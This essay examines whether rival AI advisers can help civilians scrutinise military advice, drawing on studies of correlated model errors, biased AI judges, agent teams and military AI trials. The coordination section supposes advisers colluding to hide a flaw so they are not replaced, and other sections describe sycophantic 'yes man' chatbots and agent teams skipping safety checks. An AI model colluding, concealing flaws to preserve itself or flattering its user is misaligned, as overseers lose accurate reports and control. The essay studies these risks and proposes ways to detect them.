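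The best results for debate come from mathematics, programming and logic, where researchers can check the answers. Kenton and colleagues warn that where no objective answer exists, judges may find it much harder to tell a sound argument from a merely plausible one. Elasky and colleagues hope that a critic could still break a vague judgment into smaller claims that a judge can assess, but they have not tested this. A debate about rollback in 1953 could have narrowed as the argument about the 1,024 steps did, but it might have ended with the question of whether Soviet leaders would fight to keep East Germany, and Eisenhower could not have checked the answer.

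## Whether rival AI advisers are independent

A second adviser can expose a mistake only if it does not make the same one. Two advisers' errors are independent if learning that one is wrong about a question does not change the chance that the other is also wrong. If their errors are correlated, they tend to be wrong on the same questions.

Other differences between advisers are easy to mistake for independence. Suppose a defence ministry runs two copies of one model and tells the first to defend a plan for a landing and the second to attack it. The copies will reach opposite conclusions every time. But if the model wrongly treats a certain port as able to unload tanks, the second copy will probably criticise the timetable, the fuel supply and the cost without questioning whether the port is suitable. An adviser from another company would help only if its model was right about the port. Different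 conclusions are also weak evidence of independence, because a devil's advocate disagrees by assignment, and the sponsors of Team B chose members who already disagreed with the official estimates.

Copies can still be useful, because checking an answer is a different task from producing one. The critics that helped in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues were copies of the model they checked. But a copy is unlikely to catch an error that comes from something both it and the model have wrong.

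### What agreement is worth

Suppose two advisers answer yes-or-no questions and each is wrong on a share *p* of them, here 10%. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on *p*² of the questions, or 1%. If they make exactly the same errors, both are wrong on *p*, or 10%. The error correlation, ρ, measures how far a pair has moved from the first case (ρ = 0) towards the second (ρ = 1). The distance between the two cases is *p* − *p*², which equals *p*(1 − *p*), so:

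P(both wrong) = *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

If two advisers are each wrong on 10% of questions and their errors have a correlation of 0.6, both are wrong on 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.09 = 0.064, or 6.4%, of the questions. The second adviser therefore contradicts the first on only 3.6 of every 10 errors the first makes.

| | Independent errors | Error correlation of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Both advisers right | 81% | 86.4% |
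| Only one adviser right | 18% | 7.2% |
| Both advisers wrong | 1% | 6.4% |
| Share of the first adviser's errors that the second contradicts | 90% | 36% |
| Chance that the advisers are wrong when they agree | 1.2% | 6.9% |

If two advisers are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, agreement between them lowers the chance of error to about 1%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, agreement lowers it only to 6.9%. A leader may assume the errors are independent, but cannot tell from the agreement itself whether they are. Correlated advisers also agree more often, on about 93% of questions instead of 82%, so they will seem more reliable even though their agreement offers less protection against error.

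### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of 14,042 four-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong answers. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) compared each of 130 models with models of similar ability from other developers, and also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

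Newer models also tend to make the same errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), Hossain, Yousefi and Lim asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three rival companies, to pick the better of two responses in 400 cases where the right choice was known. The models were right 91 to 93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, close to the figure in the example above, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

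Hossain and colleagues also convert error correlations into an effective number of independent advisers, *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ), where *n* is the number of advisers and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Two advisers with an error correlation of 0.6 are worth about 1.25 independent advisers. The number is even lower for copies of one model. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on questions that require rough numerical estimates. Thirty answers from one model were typically worth about 1.1 independent answers, and 30 answers from different models were worth 1.65.

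Forecasting is closer to intelligence work than answering multiple-choice questions is. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. Some correlation is unavoidable, because an event nobody could have predicted makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. But human forecasters face such events too, and the paper cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among them. That range comes from earlier research on other questions, so the size of the gap between models and people is uncertain.

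Models can still fail together in a larger panel. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and all 67 failed on 5.2% of the problems. The correlations between pairs of models would have predicted only 2.3%, so a government that checked its advisers two at a time would underestimate how often the whole panel fails. However, the 5.2% represents only 17 problems, and a mistake in the answer key would also make every model seem wrong.

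Even when one model has the right answer, the others may outvote it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Debate can be more accurate than voting if a lone dissenter can show the others why they are wrong, but this often fails among AI systems. In *SLMJury*, no debate among small AI judges was more accurate than its strongest member working alone.

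Combining models sometimes helps. In *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026) chose nine small models for their variety, used the pattern of agreement among them to estimate which were reliable, and gave those more weight. The combination scored 76.9%, two percentage points above the best single model.

### Difficult questions or shared blind spots

Independent AI models can still fail the same questions if those questions are hard. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that much of the evidence for correlated errors may reflect this. When they accounted for the difficulty of each question, most of the extra correlation between models shrank, and some of it turned slightly negative.

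They also found a problem with their own correction for question difficulty. Nobody knows in advance how difficult a question is for an AI, so researchers infer it from how many models get it wrong. If all the models share a blind spot, the questions it affects will look difficult. When the researchers examined only OpenAI's models, which presumably have a lot in common, the correlation seemed to vanish, and it reappeared as they added models from other companies. They conclude that the data cannot settle whether shared blind spots or question difficulty explains the correlation. Hossain and colleagues measured difficulty by the performance of a separate group of weaker models, and the correlation between the leading models hardly changed. This result favours shared blind spots, although strong and weak models may find different questions hard.

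A leader who hears the advisers agree has the same problem in either case. If 15% of questions are hard, each adviser independently gets two-thirds of these wrong, and both get everything else right, then each is wrong on 10% of all questions and both are wrong on 6.7%, slightly more than in the example with a correlation of 0.6. But the cause does affect what the leader should do. If the advisers make errors on the same questions because those questions are hard, replacing one adviser with another of similar ability will not help, and the leader should be most suspicious of agreement on questions that experts would find hard.

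### AI judges that favour similar models

A minister might ask a third AI to decide between the two advisers. Goel and colleagues tested nine AI judges and found that all gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. One Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67% correct, although the Llama model was more accurate. This happens partly because a judge will mark a wrong answer as correct if it would make the same mistake itself.

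Later studies separated this bias from the quality of the answers. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), judges from four model families compared answers by other models. Each judge gave its own family's answers 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than the other judges gave the same answers. Judges also preferred text they could easily predict, which may explain much of the effect. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked their own and one another's answers to medical questions. Each ranked its own answer higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average.

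These biases are modest, but they matter most when two advisers are nearly equal, which is when a minister would want a third opinion. If one adviser and the judge come from the same model family, the other adviser starts at a disadvantage.

### Where shared errors come from

Developers train their models on much of the same public text, so a false claim that is common in that text can end up in all of them. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, present evidence that models learn to give similar answers during this first stage of training. They took a model that had completed only that stage and trained it to write metaphors, using examples on other subjects. It soon began to favour certain comparisons, such as time to a river. When they added an example that compared time to a sandwich, the model kept comparing time to a river. Later training could strengthen an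 existing preference, but a single example could not create a new one.

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that leading models often give very similar answers to open-ended requests, such as requests for metaphors. Writing metaphors is very different from planning a war, but listing a government's options is also an open-ended task, and two advisers that list the same three options leave out the same fourth one. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute the strength of the effect. They found that 20 to 32% of answers with different ideas counted as similar by the original study's standard because they answered the same request. Some similarity remained after they corrected for this.

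Companies also use similar methods in the later stages of training, but the evidence that this causes shared errors is weaker. Hossain and colleagues gave three small models a common form of this training, and the correlation between the models' errors fell slightly.

One model can also learn from another's output, a practice called distillation. Agarwal, Khare and Kumar (2026) tested this in *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?*, using programs that classify the particles from collisions. They trained five small "student" models on the predictions of six larger "teachers". Every student became more accurate, but the students also picked up mistakes that only their own teacher made. These were not language models, but the experiment shows that the same training that improves a model can make it less independent.

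Student models can even inherit traits that have nothing to do with their training material. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers told a model to love cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. Another model trained on those numbers could come to favour cats too. This happens most consistently when both models derive from the same original. Buyers may not know about such links. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) found signs of heavy distillation in most well-known models of the time, with Claude, Doubao and Gemini as exceptions, but this had to be inferred from the models' answers.

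Two advisers whose models have nothing in common may still rely on the same intelligence, just as the three Solarium teams heard the same briefings. If a forged document or a faulty sensor misleads both advisers on 5% of questions, both will be wrong on at least 5%, however different their training. The experiments above provide little evidence about this problem, because they test models on questions whose facts the researchers believe to be sound. In government, misleading intelligence could cause more shared error than anything in the models, because an adversary has good reason to corrupt a source that every adviser uses.

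### Shared error and coordination

Advisers can also fail together by coordinating, which means that each adjusts its advice to what the other will say in order to reach a common aim. For example, two systems might both fail to report a flaw because exposing it would lead the ministry to replace them. Advisers can make the same error without a common aim. They can also have a common aim without coordinating, since two advisers that each favor plans with a large role for AI will lean the same way even if neither has any information about the other.

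The evidence for shared error is extensive. The models in those studies answered separately, so coordination is an unlikely explanation for their matching mistakes. There is much less evidence that AI advisers coordinate against the person they advise. Researchers take the possibility seriously, and Lewis Hammond and colleagues include collusion in their classification of failures among AI systems, alongside conflict and failure to coordinate when it would help. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) expects AI agents to deal with one another far more often, but says it is very uncertain what that will look like on a large scale.

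A ministry could look for coordination by asking each adviser the same questions twice, once after telling it that the other adviser will check its answers and once without saying so. Shared errors should stay about the same, whereas coordination would probably depend on what each adviser expected of the other. Preventing the advisers from exchanging messages would make coordination harder but would not reduce shared errors. Two copies of one model might still coordinate, since each could work out what it would do in the other's place.

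### Mutual review in teams of agents

A team of AI agents can also miss a problem that each agent is able to see. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, found that teams of agents were better than single agents at reaching business goals but behaved less ethically or safely. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, investigated why and tried several remedies.

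In one task, the agents had to write a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, which was fatal in the exercise if missed. Their goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but they could not meet both. The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the same model's gap between team and single agent was three points, the smallest of the five models. A model's behaviour on its own was therefore a poor guide to how a team of its copies would behave.

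Critique did not consistently close the gap. The researchers tried separate reviewers for each programmer, programmers who reviewed one another, and review by the manager, each with and without instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped only some models.

The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change anyone's work, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements. This agent was another copy of the same model, so it did not bring an independent view, but it now had the job of checking for safety problems. In the ordinary teams, agents were less likely to test the finished program, to notice harm or to fix it. These three differences accounted for about 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, but much less of it on the news task.

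The result applies only partly to rival advisers. Srinivasan and colleagues used only Claude models, never mixed models within a team, and gave every agent the same goals, so no agent had an incentive to defeat another's argument. But the experiment shows that adding a reviewer achieves little if the reviewer checks only one part of the work, and that some failures that look like shared blind spots happen because no agent looked for the problem.

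### Different suppliers, different evidence and people

Buying the second adviser from another supplier is the easiest remedy, but its benefit varies. *Hidden Clones* (2026), a study of models that interpret images, found an average correlation of 0.67 within a family of models and 0.53 between families. For leading models, Hossain and colleagues found almost the same correlation within one company (0.40) as between companies (0.42). Using a different supplier also protects against faults confined to one company's models, such as a bad update or deliberate tampering. These correlations do not measure that protection.

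Weaker models are more independent of the leading ones. In the same study, the errors of small open models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of leading models, but the small models were wrong much more often. The formula above, adapted for unequal error rates, shows what a minister would gain and lose by using a small model to check an adviser that is wrong 8% of the time.

| Second adviser | Its own error rate | Error correlation with the first | Share of the first adviser's errors it contradicts | Share of the first adviser's correct answers it contradicts |
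|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another leading model | 8% | 0.56 | 40% | 4% |
| A small open model | 34% | 0.07 | 55% | 33% |

The small model would catch more errors, but it would also dispute a third of the sound advice. When it objected, the first adviser would be wrong only about one time in eight. That may be acceptable for a few decisions a year, if the ministry has people to investigate each objection, but it would be exhausting for daily advice.

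Advisers that use different models can still make the same mistake if they are given the same false evidence. If one relies on satellite images and the other on intercepted messages, a single forgery is less likely to mislead both. But each adviser then knows less, and their disagreements are harder to follow. The ministry could reduce this problem by having them write their first answers separately and then exchange sources. Someone would also have to trace the sources, because reports from two agencies may go back to the same informant.

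A human team probably offers the most independence. If the team's errors had a correlation of 0.2 with an AI adviser's, and each was wrong 10% of the time, the team would contradict 72% of the adviser's errors. But the range of 0.1 to 0.3 in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* is for the correlation between people. The correlation between people and models could be higher, because models learn from human writing and may share many human misconceptions. The team would also lose much of its independence if it read the AI's assessment before forming its own. Human experts can also share a blind spot without using AI, as Israel's intelligence chiefs did about Hamas in 2023.

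Whichever remedy a ministry chooses, it can test whether its advisers are independent. Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring accuracy and shared mistakes on a small set of cases with trusted answers. An adviser that is wrong 10% of the time would make about ten errors on 100 past questions. A second adviser with the same error rate would repeat about one of them if its errors were independent, and about six if the correlation were 0.6, a difference large enough to notice. The questions would have to postdate the models' training, or the models might have memorized the answers. The questions would also have to resemble the decisions the ministry will face. This is hardest for events such as surprise attacks, because no ministry has a hundred recent examples.

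## Rival AI advisers in civilian scrutiny of military advice

In civilian scrutiny, elected or appointed officials question military advice before deciding whether to follow it. They have always questioned officers, but some of the advice officers now bring them began as AI output.

### What the American military already uses

AI is most visible in the choice of targets. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that in the 2026 campaign against Iran, Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude, through Maven Smart System, to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. In late June the Pentagon announced Agent Network, a set of AI agents that continuously scan intelligence and give commanders options "within seconds". The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* stresses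 that the agents do not select or strike targets on their own.

Civilians are usually more concerned with plans than with single targets, and the use of AI is spreading in planning too. In DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands generating war plans ‘faster and sooner’ with AI* (2026), General Randall Reed, the head of Transportation Command, describes using AI to give other commanders options earlier. The Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) describes a July trial of COA-GPT, an experimental system that generates and compares possible ways to carry out a mission, which the military calls courses of action.

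Two Air Force experiments in 2025 give some idea of how good such plans are. In DASH-2, human staff wrote three courses of action in about 16 minutes, and AI tools wrote ten in about eight seconds. Some of the AI's plans would not have worked because of subtle errors, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). In DASH-3, 97% of the best tools' options were viable, compared with 48% of those that people wrote, as Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. This compares the best tools with typical human performance. The simulation also could not fully handle weather, which was a factor in the DASH-2 errors, so the organisers added its effects by hand. Viability also measures only whether a plan could work, not whether it would be wise to carry out.

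Thunderforge, a project the Pentagon announced in March 2025, is the closest thing the military has to an AI critic. Several AI agents examine a war plan from the standpoint of different military domains and flag weaknesses that planners have missed. Indo-Pacific Command tried parts of it in a tabletop exercise that June, according to beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*. *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, from the contractor Scale AI, advertises a 36% reduction in planning time. *Media Monitor* (2026) adds that independent testers found the teams' work at least as good as that of control groups. Neither result shows how many real flaws the critics found or missed. In a separate paper on AI wargaming, Scale AI concedes that there is "too little comparative evidence" to guide what the military buys.

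### An AI plays Russia

*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a November 2025 game in which researchers at George Mason University had an AI red team play Russia against 15 military representatives of 12 NATO countries. The AI was an off-the-shelf version of ChatGPT that was already old by then. Its instructions gave different weights to Russian institutions and included a penalty for escalation.

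The crisis began when Russia anchored a drilling platform in Norwegian waters near Svalbard. When Norway tried to inspect it, the AI blocked the way with armed coast guard vessels, protested to the UN Security Council, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and staged footage that made Norway look like the aggressor. Some NATO players wanted to press on, while others feared a public defeat.

The players and four outside experts on Russia found the AI's moves coherent but too reasonable. It never made a nuclear threat or did anything wildly disproportionate. Wolfe attributes this partly to the escalation penalty, so the people who wrote the instructions had partly decided how aggressive Russia would be before the game began. The AI also based an exclusion zone on a maritime safety treaty that doesn't provide for one. The Latvian attaché noticed the error, but a minister without that expertise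 might well have believed the AI.

The game shows that an AI adversary can force experienced people into difficult choices. It had no human red team for comparison, and nobody knows what Russia would have done.

### The proposal for a "Chief Skeptic"

In April 2026 Forrest Woolley and Richard McConnell, two retired officers at the US Army Command and General Staff College, proposed an AI designed to disagree. Their article in Small Wars Journal, *The Case for Engineering an AI Partner for Intellectual Honesty*, calls it a "Chief Skeptic". It would make leaders list competing hypotheses and compare each piece of evidence with all of them. It would also reject phrases such as "it's likely" and require a probability instead.

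Woolley and McConnell believe that such a system would have discredited the case that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction by making policymakers consider that Saddam Hussein was bluffing. They did not test this claim, and they chose disasters whose causes are now well known. In 2002 it would presumably have raised false hypotheses too. Asking advisers for numbers does not solve the problem either, since Obama's advisers gave him several different ones in 2011.

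An article from Harvard's Belfer Center makes the related claim that AI planning agents could reduce groupthink and the habit of telling superiors what they want to hear, but it too offers no test of the claim.

### Five premises

None of these trials measured whether a second AI helps a civilian leader judge the advice of the first. The case for rival AI advisers therefore has to rest on argument, and it needs all of these premises:

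1. Civilians cannot check the first adviser's work themselves.
2. A rival will expose the faults that matter.
3. The civilian can use what the rival exposes.
4. The people who set up the contest compose it fairly.
5. The contest fits the time available.

An official is unlikely to notice that a plan specifies the wrong sensor when the software that wrote it outperforms trained staff. But civilians could never check a general's plan either, and they relied on other officers to do it. Jensen, in *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, still wants human experts to verify what AI recommends. One objection is that people cannot keep up, since a thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. This is a good objection for targets, but ministers do not usually rule on them one at a time. When the question is whether to attack another country, a few dozen officers can spend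 two days on a single plan. The objection is therefore weaker for the large decisions that ministers make themselves than for decisions that arrive in bulk. For those, a minister would do better to contest the rules for ranking targets.

Rival models often make the same mistakes, and they may also rely on the same misleading measure. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, recalls how the Pentagon judged progress in Vietnam by counting enemy dead. Units exaggerated the count to please their superiors, and even an accurate count would not have measured the enemy's determination. Two AI advisers given those figures could have argued at length about the trend, but the figures did not include the commanders' own doubts about the measure. Gallitelli cites a study in which only 2% of American commanders thought the body count was effective.

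Defenders of a rival adviser can answer that it can be worth consulting even if it misses some faults, and that a ministry can have it look beyond the official data, for example by interviewing commanders in confidence. That would probably work, but much of the benefit would come from asking the commanders, which a minister can do without a second AI.

People who judged AI debates about unfamiliar subjects often did only a little better than guessing. Kane and Chaudhry warn that operators may defer too readily to articulate recommendations with precise coordinates and ranked targets, and a rival AI's objections will be just as articulate. But the people in those experiments had to pick a side using only the debate, while a minister can send someone to find out more, take a smaller step or wait. A rival's objections are most useful when they lead to a question that somebody can answer, such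 as whether an adversary held the same exercise last year, rather than whether it will see a strike as limited.

An official can tilt a contest between AI advisers with a few words of instruction, whereas the sponsors of Team B had to find outsiders who held the opinions they wanted. The Council on Foreign Relations article describes a study in which telling a model to "be cautious" or to "consider de-escalation" significantly reduced its escalatory advice. The researchers present this as reassuring because developers can make a warlike model safer. But someone who wanted a war could presumably use the same technique to make a model more aggressive, and the minister might never see the instructions.

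A ministry can rerun a contest between AI advisers with different instructions and suppliers to see whether the advice changes, whereas nobody could rerun Team B with different members. If adding three words to the instructions reverses a recommendation, the minister learns that the evidence did not settle the matter. Somebody outside the planning staff would have to keep the instructions and run the variations. The tests would go out of date quickly, since a Pentagon strategy of January 2026 requires the department to adopt leading models within 30 days of their release.

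Control of the evidence is harder to detect. A rival AI adviser cannot cite a report it was never given, so rerunning the contest would not reveal the omission. The minister could ask officials to list the sources they left out and have someone read a random sample.

The military buys AI planning systems to decide faster than an enemy, and a minister who stops to hold a debate between rival AI advisers loses some of that advantage. The debate takes only minutes, but people need longer to read the arguments, check facts and think. AI planning could free up that time. If it cut analysis time by 36%, Scale AI's figure, a staff that used to need 48 hours would save about 17. Commanders will be tempted to use those hours to act sooner, so the minister would have to reserve some of them in advance for challenging the advice. A ministry can also hold these debates in peacetime, on plans it may need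 later, but none of this helps once missiles are in the air.

### An invented case: a strike within 48 hours

In an invented case, a defence minister learns at 8 a.m. on a Monday that a hostile neighbour seems to be preparing to fire missiles at the naval base where most of the fleet is in harbour. The armed forces' AI planning staff puts the chance of an attack at 80%, citing satellite pictures of fuel trucks and intercepted orders that recall missile crews from leave. It recommends bombing the missile depot before 8 a.m. on Wednesday, because after that the launchers will scatter and nobody will be able to find them.

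The minister does not know about three weaknesses in the recommendation. The neighbour recalls its crews in the same week every year for an exercise. The ministry's own drones followed scattered launchers for six days last spring. Nobody has suggested sending the fleet to sea.

*A rival estimate.* A second AI, from another supplier, analyses the same intelligence without seeing the first one's conclusion. It takes the yearly exercise into account and estimates a 35% chance of attack. The minister now has to decide how likely an attack is. Averaging the two estimates to get 57.5% would be a mistake, because they differ mostly over whether this year's recall resembles earlier ones, which an analyst might be able to check within hours. Even if the rival is right about the exercise, it could still be wrong about the danger, since an exercise is good cover for an attack. It does not assess the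 deadline or the fleet, because its task was only to estimate the threat.

A *single critic* is another AI that reads the recommendation and reports whether it agrees and why. Here it points out that the Wednesday deadline depends on losing track of the launchers, and that the drones did not lose them last spring. There may therefore be more time than the planning staff assumed, but if clouds will ground the drones this week, the objection is accurate but irrelevant. The minister has to decide whether it is serious enough to delay the plan. The critic could do more harm by approving the plan, because the minister would feel that someone had checked the whole decision. The critic would have considered only the recommendation, which did not mention moving the fleet.

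*Assigned advocacy.* The minister's office tells one AI to argue for the strike, another to argue for a warning delivered through an ally, and a third to argue for sending the fleet to sea and waiting. The minister has to decide what to do. To compare the strike with waiting, the minister's staff score the possible harm, counting the loss of the fleet in harbour as 100. They expect the strike to prevent any attack but to provoke retaliation, which they count as 40 whatever the neighbour had been planning. If the fleet is at sea, an attack on the base counts as 30, and moving the ships costs 2. Multiplying each harm by its probability gives the expected harm:

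| | If an attack is 80% likely | If an attack is 35% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Strike the depot | 40 | 40 |
| Wait, with the fleet in harbour | 80 | 35 |
| Wait, with the fleet at sea | 26 | 12.5 |

While the fleet stays in harbour, the choice depends on which estimate is right. Once the fleet can leave, waiting is better under either estimate, so the minister can decide without settling the argument about the neighbour's intentions.

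Assigned advocacy could also mislead the minister. All three advocates take the 80% from the same briefing, so none of them mentions the exercise. The figure of 30 comes from the advocate for going to sea, which has an incentive to keep it low. If enemy submarines are waiting outside the harbour, the true figure might be 60. The expected harm of waiting at sea would then be 50 if an attack is 80% likely and 23 on the lower estimate. The strike is better in the first case, so the minister needs a reliable estimate of the likelihood of attack after all. The advocate for the strike should point this out if it knows about the submarines.

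With two days, the minister could use all three arrangements. The critic should go first, starting with the deadline, because it determines how much time there is for everything else. The advocates should come next, and the rival estimate can wait until it is clear that the choice depends on it. Only the minister should set the scores, because counting a lost fleet as 100 and retaliation as 40 is a judgment about which losses the country should risk, and no AI has the authority to make it.

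### Choosing the adviser that agrees

A minister who already wants to bomb the depot may not want the advice contested. By August 2026, GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial chatbots, had reached 1.5 million users (Nichols, *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, 2026). Crispin Burke, a retired Army pilot, argues in *GenAI.mil* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) that such tools give senior leaders a "yes man" who is always on call. Chatbots are given only one side of a dispute, tend to agree with the user, and will often change their answer if the user rephrases the question. Burke quotes Major General Hank Taylor, the top US Army officer in Korea: "Chat and I are really close lately." Burke's article is an opinion piece with no measurements of how officers behave, but it is a useful caution against hoping that AI will end the habit of telling leaders what they want to hear.

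On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon raised the number of AI companies cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight. This made it possible to use one company's model to challenge another's on those networks, but it also let a leader shop around for the advice they wanted. If each of eight models had a 20% chance of endorsing a strike, and they answered independently, the chance that at least one would endorse it would be 83%. Shared errors would lower that figure, but asking each model several times would raise it.

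Presidents have always been able to look for a general who agrees with them, but a general who disagreed remembers doing so and may tell a colleague or a congressional committee. A leader can also ask chatbots until one gives the answer they want, and the discarded answers disappear unless somebody saves them. A government could therefore fix the models and the wording of the question in advance, and show every answer to the leader's senior colleagues. The leader could still ask a chatbot privately beforehand, but would find it harder to use the result to persuade anyone else.

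### More objections than anyone can check

A human critic who raises an objection has spent time on it and risks looking foolish. An AI critic can produce 200 objections to a strike plan in a few minutes. If an officer needs 20 minutes to check each one, the whole list takes about 67 hours, and the deadline for a decision passes first. An official who wanted to delay the strike could keep asking for more objections, while one who wanted it to go ahead could list an important objection about drones at number 140 and truthfully say that the minister had received it.

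The minister could limit the critic to three objections, with the most important first. For each, the critic should name the fact that would settle it and explain how the decision would change. A good critic would then raise the drones, because an officer can check their flight records and the answer affects the deadline. The limit may exclude the objection that mattered. A second critic with its own three objections would reduce that risk for little extra work, if it did not pick the same ones.

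Secrecy reduces the number of people who can check the advice. The analyst who knows about the yearly exercise may have no clearance for the strike plan, and the planners may not see the analyst's files. An AI with access to both could connect them faster than any official. But CNAS (2026), a Washington research institute, warns that large language models are vulnerable to hacking and manipulation, so a second system that can read everything also gives an enemy a second target. The second system would also need testing, and Kane and Chaudhry report that the Pentagon did not expand its evaluation capacity when it cleared the seven additional companies.

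Secrecy also hides a bad contest from legislators until long afterwards. They could at least have an inspector or a few members with security clearance review the instructions, the excluded evidence and the discarded answers while the people involved are still in office.

### Who answers for the decision

The Pentagon insists that people remain in charge. Admiral Richard Correll, who leads Strategic Command, told DefenseScoop that the command would keep a "human-in-the-loop" for decisions about nuclear forces. A commander who approves an AI's advice without understanding it would still count as a human in the loop.

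A contest between advisers could make responsibility less clear. After a failed strike, the planners could say that they had let a rival AI criticise the plan, that AI's supplier could say that its model had answered the questions it was given, and the minister could say that the case for the strike had won. The American rules do not yet prevent this. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 made assurance one of its four pillars. Assurance includes checking that AI is reliable and controllable, but Kane and Chaudhry point out that the memorandum did not make any office responsible for it.

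One official should therefore be answerable for setting up the contest between advisers, and the minister for the decision. Gerber wants military planners to give written reasons when they set aside a red team's findings. Before ordering a strike, the minister could also write down which objection came closest to changing the decision and explain in plain words why it did not, since a minister who cannot do this has probably not understood the advice.

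However, if the minister overrules an AI critic and the strike fails, the written reasons will show who ignored the warning. Most people will be more forgiving if the minister follows the critic and that turns out badly. Ministers would soon learn to obey the critic or to avoid asking for one. Feaver and Kohn's "right to be wrong" would have to include the right to overrule a machine, and legislators who review a decision should judge the reasons the minister gave at the time.

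### Advisers that nobody can follow

Military Strategy Magazine reports speculation that commanders may end up as agents of advanced AI systems, carrying out valid strategies they cannot understand. Whether a second superhuman adviser would help depends on what the two advisers disagree about.

Some disagreements are about facts that people can check. A better critic should be better at finding such facts, and even when the critic is superhuman, people can still look up the drones' flight records as easily as before. Other disagreements are about which losses to accept, which is the minister's decision anyway. In both cases the contest strengthens civilian judgment. But if the advisers disagree about how the neighbour's leaders will react to the fifth move in a crisis, and each supports its forecast with an analysis that no person can follow, the minister can only choose the adviser that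 seems more trustworthy, and so depends on two machines and on the people who selected and instructed them.

Using two AI advisers may be safer than depending on one, because an error has to get past both. That is a good reason to have the second adviser, but it does not make the arrangement civilian scrutiny, because the elected official would be approving the result without understanding the reasons for it.

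A ministry could use rehearsals to test whether its officials are swayed by the arguments or by the more persuasive adviser. Two AI advisers would argue before the minister over a past decision the minister does not know, then swap sides on another day before a different official of similar experience. If officials usually choose the same side whichever adviser defends it, they are probably responding to the arguments, but if they usually choose the same adviser, the contest is measuring persuasiveness. The test would need a few dozen such pairs of rehearsals, which is a lot of ministers' time, but their deputies and staff could take their place in most of them.

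The people who investigate disagreements also need to stay in practice. Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) cites research suggesting that people who rely on AI for a task can lose some of their ability to do it. Officers who have never written a plan will find it hard to tell a minister which of two machines has made a mistake. Having some officers plan by hand will look wasteful, since the Air Force's human planners were slower than the software and their options were viable only half as often. But without officers who have this practice, a minister whose two AI advisers disagree could only consult a third machine.
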